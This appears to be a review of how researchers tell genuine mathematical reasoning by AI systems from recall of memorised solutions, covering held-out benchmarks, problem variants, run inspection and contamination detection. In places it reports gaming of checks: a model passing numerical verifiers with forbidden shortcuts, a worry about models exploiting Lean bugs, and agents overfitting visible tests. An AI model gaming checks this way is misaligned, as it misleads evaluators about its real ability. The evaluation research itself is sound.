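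Some of the solutions also depend on heavy computation, for which papers are of limited use. For example, in 2013 Zhi-Wei Sun made a conjecture about the remainders when the numbers 2<sup>*k*</sup> − *k*, for *k* = 1, 2, 3 and so on, are divided by a fixed number *n*. Sun conjectured that every possible remainder appears in fewer than 2(*p<sub>n</sub>* − 1) terms, where *p<sub>n</sub>* is the *n*th prime. A Claude model disproved this with *n* = 550,172, for $56. The remainder 63,945 does not appear in the first 17,135,926 terms, which is more terms than the conjecture allows.

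An offline agent can therefore produce new mathematics, at least on obscure problems, although the best model that Adamczewski and Bloom tested scored 3% on the 68 harder problems in *FrontierMath Erdős*. But both libraries held few solutions, if any, and a library that runs up to the present could expose an agent to solutions, as the live web can. An offline result is hard to interpret without knowing the cutoff date of the agent's library.

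### What the weights still contribute

An offline setting is least informative for problems whose solutions have been public for years, as Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) acknowledge directly in *RMA*. Their system, RMA, keeps a structured record of a proof attempt while a language model repeatedly criticises and repairs the proof. They disabled web search and page fetching and tested it on 300 already-solved research problems from Formal Conjectures, a public collection of problems written in Lean. Using Claude Opus 4.8, RMA proved 213 of the 300 (71%), while the same model without RMA proved 121.

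Zhao and colleagues state that disabling search stopped the system from retrieving published solutions but does not rule out that the solutions were in the model's training data. Many of the results may have been public before the model's training cutoff.

They make a similar statement about web filtering. To compare versions of RMA, they used 30 solved problems from research papers and left web access on. They blocked every version and mirror of each problem's source paper and of the papers known to contain its solution, along with any page that quoted the problem. This filter is more thorough than most, but they acknowledge that it doesn't show the solutions were absent from the training data. They therefore use the scores only for that comparison and don't present them as a contamination-free solve rate.

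Comparing versions of a system is a sensible use of problems that may be contaminated, because the versions all run on the same model and so have the same solutions in their weights. In one comparison, mathematicians graded proofs without knowing which version had written them. They passed 25 of 30 from the full system and 16 of 30 from a version that kept only summaries of its earlier work, a gap that different training data cannot explain.

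Even without internet access, better recall could explain at least part of a system's lead over another. A system that makes more attempts, or prompts the model in more ways, has more chances to retrieve something stored in the weights. In Wu and colleagues' experiment with Qwen, even changing the prompt format had a large effect. RMA's lead of 92 problems over Opus 4.8 on Formal Conjectures may likewise come from better reasoning, more effective recall or both. This doubt doesn't apply to First Proof, another of the study's tests, because its problems appeared after the models' cutoffs.

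"Search disabled" in a paper does not always mean that the agent was offline. In one test, Zhao and colleagues switched off RMA's literature module, but its other modules kept their web tools. They explain that the test measured the value of organised literature search.

If the isolation holds, an offline result shows that the agent did not fetch the solution during the test, but it does not show where the solution came from. Researchers can estimate reasonably well how much online material contributes by comparing the same agent's scores with and without web access. If they also log the pages the agent visits, they can see how much of that material was the answer itself.

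A low offline score is easier to interpret than a high one because it limits how much recall could have contributed. GPT-6.1-sol solved seven of 40 problems closed-book, so recall can account for at most seven solutions in that setting. A high score on public problems sets no useful limit. RMA's 213 proofs could be mostly reasoning or mostly recall, and stricter isolation would not help to tell which.

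## Which problems can a model not have memorised?

A model can't have memorised a complete solution that nobody had found, or that only a few people had seen, when its training ended. Researchers get such problems from unpublished research, private question sets, material newer than the model, and open problems in mathematics. A good score on them is therefore better evidence of ability than RMA's 213 proofs of already-solved problems. But a model can still use ideas it memorised from related work, and once somebody publishes a solution, later models could memorise it.

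### Solved but not yet published

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, collects problems its contributors have solved in their own research but not yet published. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) posed the first batch of ten questions in early February, and the answers stayed encrypted until 13 February.

The organisers wanted questions whose answers had never appeared online, in talks or in any public forum, but this proved difficult. Martin Hairer, who contributed the first question, had earlier posted a short proof sketch on his homepage, and ChatGPT 5.2 Pro quoted it. For another question, the best AI solution was better than that of the contributor, Tamara Kolda, who then searched the literature and found the main idea in an older paper.

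To judge how hard the questions were, the organisers also had to show them to AI systems. They switched off the option to share their chats for training, but by their reading of the terms, Google still kept chats for 3 days and OpenAI for 30. Google could keep chats for up to 3 years if human reviewers had read them.

The first batch had no rules about human help and no formal grading. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, some of the submitted solutions were nearly impossible to check, and it could be hard to tell how much of the work the AI had done alone.

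The second batch closed most of these gaps. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, asked contributors not to discuss their problems with any AI system except through a service that retained no data. The preliminary tests used the same service and excluded ChatGPT 5.5 Pro because it wasn't available on those terms. Because of these tests, the organisers dropped two candidate problems that followed quickly from published results. They ran the main test themselves between 28 May and 1 June, allowed only models that were already public, and released the solutions on 10 June, so no solution could have been in a model's weights unless it had leaked.

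Four systems had 24 hours to attempt the ten problems without human help. One was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and the others were academic systems that call public models many times. They produced 39 solutions instead of 40 because one run failed for technical reasons. Thirty expert referees graded the solutions, two or three to each, without knowing which system had written them. For seven of the ten problems, at least one solution earned a passing grade, meaning it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. In *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, Howlett (2026) credits the best system with six or seven correct answers and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with four or five. The counts are ranges because some solutions were borderline.

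Even if a problem is kept secret, a model may have memorised a published proof that helps solve it, as one of the seven problems illustrates. A paper Möbius band is a strip of paper joined into a loop with a half-twist. In a paper published in 2025, Richard Schwartz proved that the strip must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide, which settled a conjecture from 1977. For First Proof, he posed a related problem about maps that stretch and squeeze triangles, so that nobody could apply his theorem directly. He expected a good graduate student who knew his proof to solve it fairly quickly, but thought someone who didn't know it might need years.

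Three of the four systems solved the problem, all by translating Schwartz's published proof. Two of them reused his labels B, T, D and H without citing the paper, and one followed the proof line by line in places. The systems had limited access to papers online, so the similarity doesn't show whether they found his proof during the test or recalled it. Either way, they had the decisive idea, which counts as contamination by the definition used here even though the exact problem was new.

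Other solutions relied less on existing work. On a problem about random processes, one system found a correct proof that differed from the contributors' own and impressed the referees. On a probability problem, another system proved what appears to be a new inequality for a family of cases, but missed the connection to a known conjecture that the contributors had used.

First Proof (2026) published the results of a third batch on 14 October. The best system got nine of ten problems right, GPT-6 Astra on its own got seven, and each problem was solved by at least one system. GPT-6 Astra's answers cost $36 in total. Referees judged the citations adequate in only four of its ten solutions, so readers often still have to work out for themselves which ideas came from the literature. The rise from seven solved problems in the second batch to ten in the third isn't a clean measure of progress. *From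 Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against combining the two batches, because both the problems and the scoring changed.

The method's main drawback is that it takes a lot of experts' time. Abouzaid and colleagues estimate that a mathematician may produce only a few suitable problems a year, and each batch needs about 30 referees. A score based on ten problems is also imprecise. If a model solves seven, the standard error is about 14 percentage points. Each batch can be used only once, because the organisers publish the solutions.

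### Private question sets

A private set can be larger and last longer. The research organisation Epoch AI has published only 12 of the several hundred expert-level problems in FrontierMath. Each answer is a number or a formula, so a program can grade it.

Whether private questions rule out memorisation depends on who has seen them. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to some of its problems and solutions, as Abouzaid and colleagues noted when they compared it with their own first batch. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, object that selective access gives some companies an advantage and that outsiders can't verify results on private questions. Such sets are also expensive. Humanity's Last Exam needed a $500,000 prize pool to attract contributors.

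*The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The best score was about 5% when the tier came out in July 2025.

OpenAI's access can explain little of this score unless OpenAI had nearly all of the tier's questions. If it had half of them and the model recalled every answer in that half, the model would still have solved at least 95.2% of the other half, because it missed only 2.4% of the whole tier. This argument does not apply to a low score. If a model scored 5%, one leaked question in twenty could account for the entire result.

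Using a private set can also expose it. When researchers test a model that runs on its developer's servers, they send the questions to the developer. An agreement not to retain data reduces this risk, but outsiders have to trust the developer to honour the agreement.

### Problems newer than the model

Balunovic and colleagues use new mathematics competitions for MathArena, so they don't need to keep the problems secret. They test models as soon as possible after the problems come out. By late 2025 they had run over 50 models on 162 problems from seven competitions. Each model answers each question four times, and its score is the average. The leaderboard marks a model's result with a warning sign if the model came out after the competition.

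Balunovic and colleagues found strong signs of contamination in the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition that many developers cite when presenting their models. The 2025 edition was safe from contamination for models released before it took place.

But the strongest models are often the newest. GPT-5 had the highest average, 91.3%, on four competitions from the first half of 2025. OpenAI released it in August, so these results carry the warning. GPT-5 may not have trained on the problems, since training data usually ends some time before a model's release. But outsiders can't check the cutoff, so the release date is a safer limit.

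The date of the solution can also be uncertain. RealMath, another benchmark, takes its questions from papers posted after the tested models' cutoffs. Papers provide far more problems than competitions do, but a result in a new paper may already have appeared in a thesis, a talk or, like Hairer's, a note on a homepage.

A new problem can also resemble an old one. Balunovic and colleagues rely on competition organisers to check that problems are original. They criticise altered versions of public problems because these need the same reasoning as the originals. The criticism also applies, to a lesser extent, to new competition problems, which usually call for techniques that contestants can practise on old ones. This is acceptable in a test of problem-solving, but it makes a high score limited evidence that a model can make discoveries.

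The MathArena experiments cost only about $2,000 in model fees, but each competition has few problems. When a model scores 90% on 30 problems, the standard error is more than five percentage points, so a single competition can't distinguish between the leading models.

### Problems that nobody has solved

Open problems offer the strongest guarantee against contamination, because there is no complete solution to memorise. They are also hard to grade, because they have no answer key. One way round this is to ask for an object that a program can check.

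*Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) presents HorizonMath, a benchmark of 113 problems. Some ask for an exact formula for a number known only numerically, others for a construction that beats the published record, and others for an object that may or may not exist. A model that only recalls the record fails the second kind, because its answer has to be strictly better. As with circle packing, though, a model might pass by using an optimiser to improve slightly on a construction it recalled.

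The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 13 of the 113 problems (11.5%). Wang and colleagues had included ten problems with known solutions for calibration, and the model solved seven of these, whose solutions it could have recalled. It solved six of the 103 open problems, or about 6%, which is the better figure for judging discovery.

HorizonMath problems are open only as far as Wang and colleagues know. AI agents with web access compiled the first list, and human experts then narrowed it. A model could have memorised a solution that they overlooked. The Kakeya construction by Bukh and Chao shows that even a team of specialists can miss one.

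Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* uses a similar approach with problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve. It started with 14 problems and had grown to 50 when Adamczewski and Bloom described it. One is to find a polynomial of degree 23 with a particular symmetry group. A program can check a candidate quickly, but no known method finds one that works.

FrontierMath Erdős instead requires formal proofs in Lean. Bloom chose the 68 conjectures that seemed hardest and most interesting from 652 open Erdős problems on his website. Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with up to $300 and 72 hours of working time. At launch, GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures (3%), and the four other models resolved none. In further attempts under looser rules, which brought total spending to over $220,000, GPT-6 Astra resolved five.

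### Checking an object or checking a proof

An object is easy to check, but Adamczewski and Bloom point out that most open problems require a proof of a general statement instead. The checks can also go wrong, because somebody has to write a separate program for each problem. In July 2026, Epoch removed two of its open problems because their verifiers could not recognise correct solutions reliably enough.

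A numerical check may also accept an answer that doesn't solve the problem. HorizonMath accepts a formula if it agrees with the known value to 20 digits, or to fewer if the value itself is less precise. Such agreement is strong evidence that the formula is correct, but doesn't prove it. A language model therefore also checks for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying in the decimal value or calculating it numerically. In one set-up, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 50 answers that passed the numerical check but used forbidden shortcuts.

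Lean avoids these problems because it checks every step of a proof. Adamczewski and Bloom accept either a proof or a disproof, so a false conjecture is still a solvable task. But some mathematics is hard to write in Lean. A model may find a correct argument but fail because it would first have to rebuild standard results that Lean's library lacks. Epoch gave similar reasons for not using Lean in its earlier benchmark, and also worried that models might exploit bugs in Lean.

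Neither kind of check can show where an answer came from. But once a solution is public, a model can usually recall a mathematical object more easily than a formal proof. A model that remembered the degree-23 polynomial would need to write down at most 24 coefficients rather than a complete Lean proof.

### Why some tasks may have no solution

A task may require an object that does not exist. One HorizonMath problem is to find three 10 × 10 grids, known as Latin squares, in which each of ten symbols appears once in every row and column. Laying any two of the grids on top of each other must also produce every possible pair of symbols. Nobody knows whether three such grids exist. If they don't, no answer can pass, and the verifier cannot accept a proof that the task is impossible.

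Epoch asked its contributors for problems that were at least 80% likely to be solvable, though many contributors were very unsure. Adamczewski and Bloom report a current estimate that 10% to 40% of the problems are unsolvable, so the highest possible score on 50 problems may be between 30 and 45. Unsolvable problems make failures harder to interpret, but they can't make a model look better than it is.

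With formal proofs, this danger is much smaller. The exception is a conjecture that Lean's basic axioms can neither prove nor disprove.

### Old ideas in new solutions

An open problem rules out copying a complete solution, but almost any solution will use ideas that were already in print. One HorizonMath problem gives an integral with a value of about 1.77425 and asks for an exact formula. GPT-5.4 Pro answered

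Γ(1/4)² / (8√π) + Γ(3/4)² / √π,

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The formula agrees with the integral to 140 digits, and the paper where the integral first appeared doesn't contain it. But the derivation that Wang and colleagues give relies on classical identities that are in many textbooks. The model could have memorised every ingredient without having seen the answer.

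Familiar methods can also solve harder problems. One of the conjectures that GPT-6 Astra resolved concerns infinite graphs that are almost two-colourable, meaning that any finite part can be coloured with two colours after deleting a few edges. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that such a graph could still need infinitely many colours, however slowly the number of deleted edges grew with the size of the part. GPT-6 Astra proved that three colours are enough if the number grows sufficiently slowly. Adamczewski and Bloom describe the argument as elementary. It removes short odd cycles in stages, then puts the edges back while controlling where the third colour appears.

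GPT-6 Astra resolved this conjecture in all six attempts, and on a first look Adamczewski and Bloom found three distinct arguments among them. This is evidence against the model having memorised a single proof, although different arguments can still use the same well-known techniques.

Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, which describes the field as of July 2026, notes that even the most impressive AI results had so far applied known techniques. Epoch said in its earlier announcement that a solution would be much weaker evidence of progress if a little-known paper had already done most of the work, but that a solution adapting known results in a new way would need no such caveat.

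### How held-out problems expire

A held-out problem is safe only for models trained before its solution came out. Once the solution is public, an agent with web access can look it up, and later models may train on it. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), for example, reused the ten problems from First Proof's second batch after their release. It switched off web search and page fetching, but only a training cutoff before 10 June 2026 guarantees that a model did not train on the solutions.

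AI systems have greatly increased the rate at which open problems are solved. In May 2026, *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* reported that an agent had resolved 9 of 353 formal statements of open Erdős problems and 44 of 492 conjectures about integer sequences. Five months later, OpenAI published results on 372 open problems in one day. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts about 234 of these (63%) as fully solved and had posed about 4,000 problems to the model. According to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026), most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

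All 68 conjectures in the FrontierMath Erdős benchmark were open in August 2026, but people and AI systems had solved 17 of them by 29 October, according to Epoch AI's web page for the benchmark. Many of these solutions came from OpenAI's October release. The models that Epoch had tested by then all had training cutoffs in June or earlier, before any of the conjectures were solved, so their scores remain valid.

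Epoch removes solved problems from FrontierMath: Open Problems, so that benchmark can't provide a stable score for comparing models. For FrontierMath Erdős, Epoch instead proposes leaving out any conjecture solved before a new model's cutoff and scoring every model in the comparison on the rest.

This is a sensible remedy, but it changes what the scores mean. A model with a cutoff at the end of October 2026 could be tested on 51 of the 68 conjectures. GPT-6 Astra's launch score on those 51 would be zero, because both of the conjectures it resolved would be excluded. The remaining conjectures are also likely to be harder, since more attempts to resolve them have failed.

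Filtering by publication date also misses solutions that a developer has found but not yet published. OpenFrontiers excludes problems that the same developer's earlier models solved, but this rule closes the gap only if the developer eventually reveals which problems those were.

The table compares the four kinds of held-out problem.

| Kind | Examples | What it rules out | Main cost | How it can fail |
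|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved but unpublished | First Proof | A memorised complete solution, if nothing has leaked | Experts to supply problems and grade proofs; each batch works once | An overlooked note or paper contains the answer or the main idea |
| Private question set | FrontierMath | Training on the questions by anyone without access | Commissioning hundreds of questions; outsiders can't check results | A developer has access, or receives the questions during testing |
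| Newer than the model | MathArena, RealMath | A memorised solution, if the dates are right | Constant renewal; competitions are small | The cutoff is uncertain, the solution appeared earlier, or the problem resembles an old one |
| Open problem | HorizonMath, FrontierMath: Open Problems, FrontierMath Erdős | A memorised complete solution, if the problem really is open | Writing verifiers or formal statements; low scores | A solution was overlooked, the task is unsolvable, or somebody has since solved it |

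## How can recall be detected on a problem that is already public?

Researchers can ask the model for the solution directly, change the problem, inspect the agent's run, measure the probability the model assigns to the solution's text, or compare models trained before and after publication. Each test can produce evidence of recall, but none can rule it out for a model that may have trained on the solution, because the model may have memorised the solution and still not produce it under the test's conditions.

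Some tests show whether the model has memorised a solution, while others show whether the agent's score depends on that memory. For example, an agent whose model has memorised the record packing of 26 circles might reach it just as often without that memory, because the problem is easy for a good optimiser.

### Asking for the construction directly

The simplest test needs no special access. The experimenter states the problem to a model with no tools, search or verifier, asks for the object itself and scores the answer. *MathConstruct* (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on competition problems in much this way. Each model had to write out an object such as a matrix or a colouring, and got feedback only on its formatting.

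A correct answer is stronger evidence of recall when the object is harder to produce without remembering it. If a model writes down the 52 centre coordinates of the record packing to four digits without running any code, it has almost certainly recalled them. Producing the 17-point graph is weaker evidence, because a model could think of the rule about square numbers and check it in its written reasoning.

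Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Reasoning*, tested for recall by preventing models from reasoning. They began open-weight models' replies with "The final answer is", so that the model had to continue with the answer, and told closed models to give only the final answer. They then compared the results with those on copies of the questions that had new numbers and a new story. In one original question, a stack of 6 books is 12 inches thick, with 80 pages to the inch, so the books average 160 pages. The altered copy has 5 notebooks in a 15-inch stack, with 90 pages to the inch, so the average is 270. A model that is just good at mental arithmetic should do equally well on both versions.

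The developers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct confirm that they trained it on the MATH training problems. Without reasoning, the model correctly answered 49.3% of a sample of these problems but only 31.3% of the altered copies. Rewording the originals without changing the numbers lowered the score only to 43.1%, so the model had linked the content of a question to its answer, not just memorised the wording. On school problems newer than the model, it scored about the same on the originals (23.3%) and the altered copies (22.2%).

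Lan and colleagues convert such differences into a score called contamination confidence. They take *p*, the probability of seeing at least as large a difference by chance, compute *B* = 1/(−e *p* ln *p*) for *p* below 1/e, and report *B*/(*B* + 1). *B* is an upper limit on how strongly the data favour contamination, so the score is an upper limit on the probability of contamination, assuming that contamination was as likely as not beforehand. A *p* of 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance, gives a score of only 0.71.

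A prompt that tests recall must not reveal the content being tested. *IdeaScientist* (2026), a study of agents that propose research ideas, asked five models to describe ten recent papers from their titles alone, because an abstract would have revealed much of the content. The models showed no reliable recall, but the study treats this as a screening check, not as proof that the models had never seen the papers.

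That caution is right, because a wrong answer is much weaker evidence about recall than a correct one. The prompt format may stop the model from reproducing what it memorised, as happened when Wu and colleagues put truncated problems into Qwen's chat format. The model may also make a mistake while reproducing a long object. Most importantly, an agent can use a memory that is too vague to pass this test, because an optimiser can work from a rough layout. It would therefore be sensible to let an optimiser refine the model's answer before scoring it, and to compare the result with what the same optimiser reaches from random starting points. With closed models, the instruction not to reason may also become less effective as developers train them more heavily to reason step by step.

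### Changing the problem

One test for recall is to change the problem and see whether the score falls. New parameters can make a memorised list of numbers useless, as happened when Gideoni and colleagues limited the radius of the circles. New wording or names only make the problem harder to recognise, and the memorised answer remains valid. Such disguises don't always work, since AlphaEvolve quickly found the known answer to the disguised block-stacking problem.

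Balunović and colleagues generate variants automatically. They read about 3,500 competition problems, kept 126 and wrote them with adjustable parameters wherever possible, which gave 475 instances. One problem asks for an *n* × *n* matrix of rank (the number of independent rows) at most 3, with zeros on the diagonal and positive numbers everywhere else. Putting (*i* − *j*)² in row *i* and column *j* works for every *n*, because it expands to *i*² − 2*ij* + *j*², and each of the three terms adds at most 1 to the rank. A model that has memorised this formula passes every variant, as with the powers of two in the Erdős problem about subset sums.

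The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, solved 53.8% of the instances on average but solved every variant of only 34.9% of the problems. Ordinary slips would also produce this difference, so it doesn't measure recall. A model that solves each of four variants 80% of the time, independently, solves all four only 41% of the time. Comparing the published instance with new ones is a better way to look for recall.

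Balunović and colleagues also had GPT-4o reword the problems. Most models did about as well as before, while o1-mini scored 4.7 percentage points lower than expected (margin of error 3.2). This suggests slight contamination at most. But to save money they left out the two best models, o1 and o3-mini, and many of the problems differed from the published versions even before the rewording.

A variant test can also miss memorisation if the model can solve the problems without it. When Lan and colleagues let Qwen2.5-Math reason normally, it solved 95.8% of a set of school problems from its training data and 96.2% of the altered copies. Without reasoning, it had done clearly better on the originals, so it had memorised something about them.

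### Are the variants simply harder?

A lower score on the variants is evidence of recall only if they are about as difficult as the original. Changing the parameters can change the difficulty a lot. In the matrix problem, *n* = 2 makes the condition on the rank trivial, because no 2 × 2 matrix has a rank above 2. When Balunović and colleagues gave a Gemini model 24 variants of each of ten problems, it solved nearly all of the smallest variants, and its success rate fell as the solutions got longer.

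New names can have an even larger effect. *Lomekwi* (Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu, 2026) describes a game in which an agent has to open locked doors and can assemble a machine to help. The doors, keys and parts get new random labels in every episode, so that the model can't rely on what it knows about similar games. In otherwise identical games, Claude Opus won 26 of 40 when the labels were single letters, 24 of 40 when they were invented words such as "mifkand", and none of 40 when they were random strings such as "5GOSZE6r". It lost track of the random strings, while the invented words led it to make up rules that the game didn't have.

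The game was new, so the model had no memorised solution to recall. Someone who replaced the names in a public problem with random strings might see a similar collapse and mistake it for proof of memorisation. The study used random labels only as a precaution and had no version with ordinary names, so it doesn't show how much ordinary names would have helped.

People can judge whether variants are equally hard. Five students compared 200 of Lan and colleagues' questions with their altered copies and rated 187 pairs as equally difficult, although only one student saw each pair. Human judgement works less well for constructions, because even an expert may not know how hard an instance is without trying it. An ordinary optimiser measures difficulty more directly. It has no memory of the published solution, so any real change in its success rate must come from the difficulty of the instances.

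Suppose an agent and an optimiser each make ten attempts at a public packing problem and ten at fresh variants of it. Success on the public problem means matching the record. The variants have no published record, so the experimenters set a target for each one by running a much longer search with several methods.

| | Public instance | Fresh variants | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 | −5 |
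| Optimiser | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 | −1 |

If the extra difficulty of the variants reduces the agent's successes by the same number as the optimiser's, the agent should succeed 8 times on them. It succeeds only 4 times, which is 40 percentage points lower. A proportional correction gives almost the same expected number, because the optimiser keeps 7/8 of its successes and 7/8 of the agent's 9 successes is 7.9.

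Ten runs per success rate are too few to be confident in this gap. Its standard error, which combines the sampling errors of all four rates, is 26 points, so the true gap could be zero. If each rate came from 40 runs and stayed the same, the standard error would be 13 points, and the gap would be unlikely to be due to chance.

Recall would then be a strong candidate explanation for the gap, but there could be others. The prompt might contain advice that suits only the public instance, or the variants might need a more complicated program, making them harder for the agent but not for the optimiser. If no gap remained, the agent could still have memorised a recipe that works on all the variants, or a solution that it could have done just as well without.

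### Inspecting the run

If the experimenters have kept a full record of a run, they can look for the point where the solution first appeared. Muthupandiyan and colleagues inspected records in this way when they screened transcripts and code for the biological tools. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) also reran parts of the search. Their dataset, EvoTrace, covers 121 runs of four search systems, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, on six mathematical tasks and ten programming-contest problems. Each run had 100 rounds, and the records include every program and prompt. Their software, EvoReplay, can repeat or alter individual steps.

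Pelleriti and colleagues studied where the improvements in such runs come from. They weren't looking for memorised solutions, and only some of their findings are relevant to recall.

The most relevant evidence comes from replays of 36 breakthroughs, which are rounds in which a run reached a new best score. The researchers sent each round's prompt to a model ten more times. The new programs nearly always ran, but almost none was identical to the original, and the median score was 76% of the original's. If the model had been reproducing memorised programs, exact copies should have been more common.

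However, this doesn't rule out recall of the construction, since different programs can produce the same object. The prompts also included material from earlier in the run, which may have contained part of the solution. A better test would be to replay a run's first prompt repeatedly and check whether the published object keeps appearing when many others would score equally well.

Another experiment separated the structure of a program from its numerical constants. The researchers took 36 programs from the middle of runs and let a standard tuning method try 24 settings of each program's constants. This improved 22 of the programs. The researchers compared the tuned program with the run's final best score in 15 cases, and it matched or beat that score in 13. On one task, placing points in a triangle, the complete run reached 0.521 and the tuned program reached 0.886.

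The later rounds of a mathematical run may add little beyond better constants, so a slow climb to the record shouldn't be treated as evidence against recall. The model may have recalled the decisive structure early on. The best place to look for recall is the first program with that structure. Constants already tuned to many digits in that program would be suspicious if nothing earlier in the run could have produced them.

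Pelleriti and colleagues also had a language model label every edit. Edits that added an outside software library were the most likely to help, with 3.58 times the odds of raising the score. This fits the evidence from circle packing that models contribute a lot just by knowing standard tools. The support is weak, though, because there were only 104 such edits, and this was the only category where the model's labels matched human labels poorly.

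In a typical run from the same study, about 30% of the lines the agent added were exact copies of lines it had deleted, usually about five rounds earlier. This share grew over time in 118 of the 121 runs. The repetition is wasted effort, but it isn't evidence that the model memorised a published solution in training, because the lines had already appeared in the run.

The researchers rescored the best programs for the contest problems on hidden tests. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, meaning their gains on the visible tests did not carry over. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve improved on the visible tests but lost 1,610 rating points on the hidden ones. Overfitting inflates a score just as contamination does, but it happens during the run. If anything, a memorised solution that had done well in the contest should have held up on the hidden tests.

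A record with no sign of recall doesn't exclude it, since a model can write a memorised idea as new code.

### Measuring the model's probabilities

Researchers with access to a model's probabilities can look for memorised text even if the model never recites it. The simplest test calculates the model's loss on a problem or its solution and flags unusually low values. A version called Min-K% uses only the least probable tokens, because an unseen text usually contains a few very improbable ones. Other tests compare the loss with a second model's.

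*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses a test called CoDeC, which calculates the average log-probability of a sample's tokens twice, once for the sample alone and once with other samples from the same benchmark placed before it. The other samples usually help the model predict unfamiliar material, but with memorised material they help less or even make the predictions worse. The test needs a set of similar problems, so it isn't suited to a single construction.

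All these tests need the probability the model assigns to each token in a text the experimenter chooses. Anyone can calculate these probabilities for an open-weight model, but closed-model services generally return only the text the model generates, sometimes with probabilities for that text. Outsiders therefore can't use these tests on most of the leading models.

The tests also depend on exact wording. Lan and colleagues applied one of them to Qwen2.5-Math, again using problems from its training data. The test classifies a benchmark as contaminated if its score is above 0.85. These problems, from the MATH benchmark, scored 0.730 in their original wording, so the test missed them. Rewording lowered the score to 0.191.

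Recall of a construction is even harder to detect because the same construction can be written in many ways. A packing of 26 circles in a square can be listed in about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> orders, and the square's eight symmetries give further versions of it. A model may have memorised one of these lists but assign the others no higher probability than any other list of numbers.

Reinforcement learning makes the tests even less reliable. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) contaminated Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by fine-tuning it on half of the questions in six benchmarks, with worked answers from a stronger model. For each of ten detection methods, they measured how often it ranked a random question from the contaminated half above one from the other half, so 50% is no better than guessing. The simple loss test scored 75.5%.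 After a short period of reinforcement learning on clean questions, its score fell to 61.3%, and after 156 training steps it was close to 50%.

The model still benefited from the leaked questions after the short period of reinforcement learning, averaging 45.6% on the six benchmarks, compared with 40.5% for a model that went through both stages of training on clean data. Wang and colleagues trace the fall in the loss test's result to clipping, a common safeguard that limits how much individual answers can change the weights in one training step. Without clipping, the result fell by only about two points.

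The detection methods did even worse when contamination was the last stage of training. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned finished reasoning models on the leaked questions and worked answers, which raised one model's average score from 48.4% to 60.1%. Almost all the methods then performed close to chance. The models had become more confident on similar unseen questions as well as the leaked ones, so the leaked ones no longer stood out. The researchers used small models and contaminated them deliberately, but a negative result from these tests is still very weak evidence that a reasoning model is clean.

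### Comparing models across cutoffs

To test for recall of a particular construction, experimenters can run the same agent with two models, one trained before the construction was published and one trained after. The newer model will probably be more capable, so they also need control problems whose solutions both models, or neither, could have seen. If the newer model's advantage is much larger on the original problem than on the controls, it may be recalling the solution. If both models find the solution equally often, recall isn't necessary to find it, but the newer model may still have used it.

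A more common method is to compare one model's scores on questions from before and after its cutoff and look for a fall. In *Test of Time*, Zhang and colleagues found that the result depends heavily on how the questions are written. They had a language model write 1,643 multi-step questions based on mathematics and physics papers from a 26-month period, and tested eight models on them. Scores did not fall after the cutoffs, and rose by 2.2 percentage points on average.

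Zhang and colleagues then took 400 of the papers, blanked out terms in their abstracts and asked three of the models to fill them in. This time, scores were 0.7 to 2.3 points lower for papers from after the cutoff. The drop was 3.5 to 5.3 points for three older models on another collection of papers. GPT-4 and GPT-4o also do worse on problems from after their cutoffs in LiveCodeBench, a set of dated programming problems, but this drop disappeared when a language model reworded the problems without changing their solutions.

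An experiment with OLMo 2 by Zhang and colleagues suggests an explanation. They chose 40 papers from the model's public training data and estimated which of 10,000 training documents had most influenced its answers to questions about each paper. The source paper ranked first in 77.5% of cases for fill-in questions, but in only 17.5% for multi-step questions about the same papers.

A model may have memorised answers even if its score doesn't fall on newer questions, as Zhang and colleagues point out. But a fall doesn't prove memorisation, since newer questions may be harder or use terms the model knows less well.

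A score can also be similar before and after a model's training cutoff because recall would hardly affect it. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) used GPT-4.1, which has a cutoff of June 2024, to propose astronomy research questions as if it were 2010, 2015, 2020 or 2024. It then checked whether later research had answered them. With one method of generating questions, the success rate was 14.7% for the dates within the model's training period and about the same for 2024. But the questions were broad, scoring only about 1.1 out of 3 for specificity, so knowing what happened next may not have helped much.

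Some developers train models only on much older texts. *Introducing talkie* describes models trained on text from before 1931. They can't have memorised Python programs from this text, because Python did not exist. The developers gave these models and matching modern ones a Python test, with example functions in the prompt and 100 tries at each problem. According to The Daily Pac (2026), the old-text models did far worse but improved slowly with size. The Decoder describes one success, in which the model wrote a function to decode a simple cipher by changing an addition to a subtraction. The model can't have memorised this solution, though it may have relied heavily on the examples in the prompt.

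The largest of these models has 13 billion weights. talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* page also offers a modern version with the same design, trained with the same amount of computation. Comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of contamination, because the modern model has also learned Python and much of the mathematics developed since 1930.

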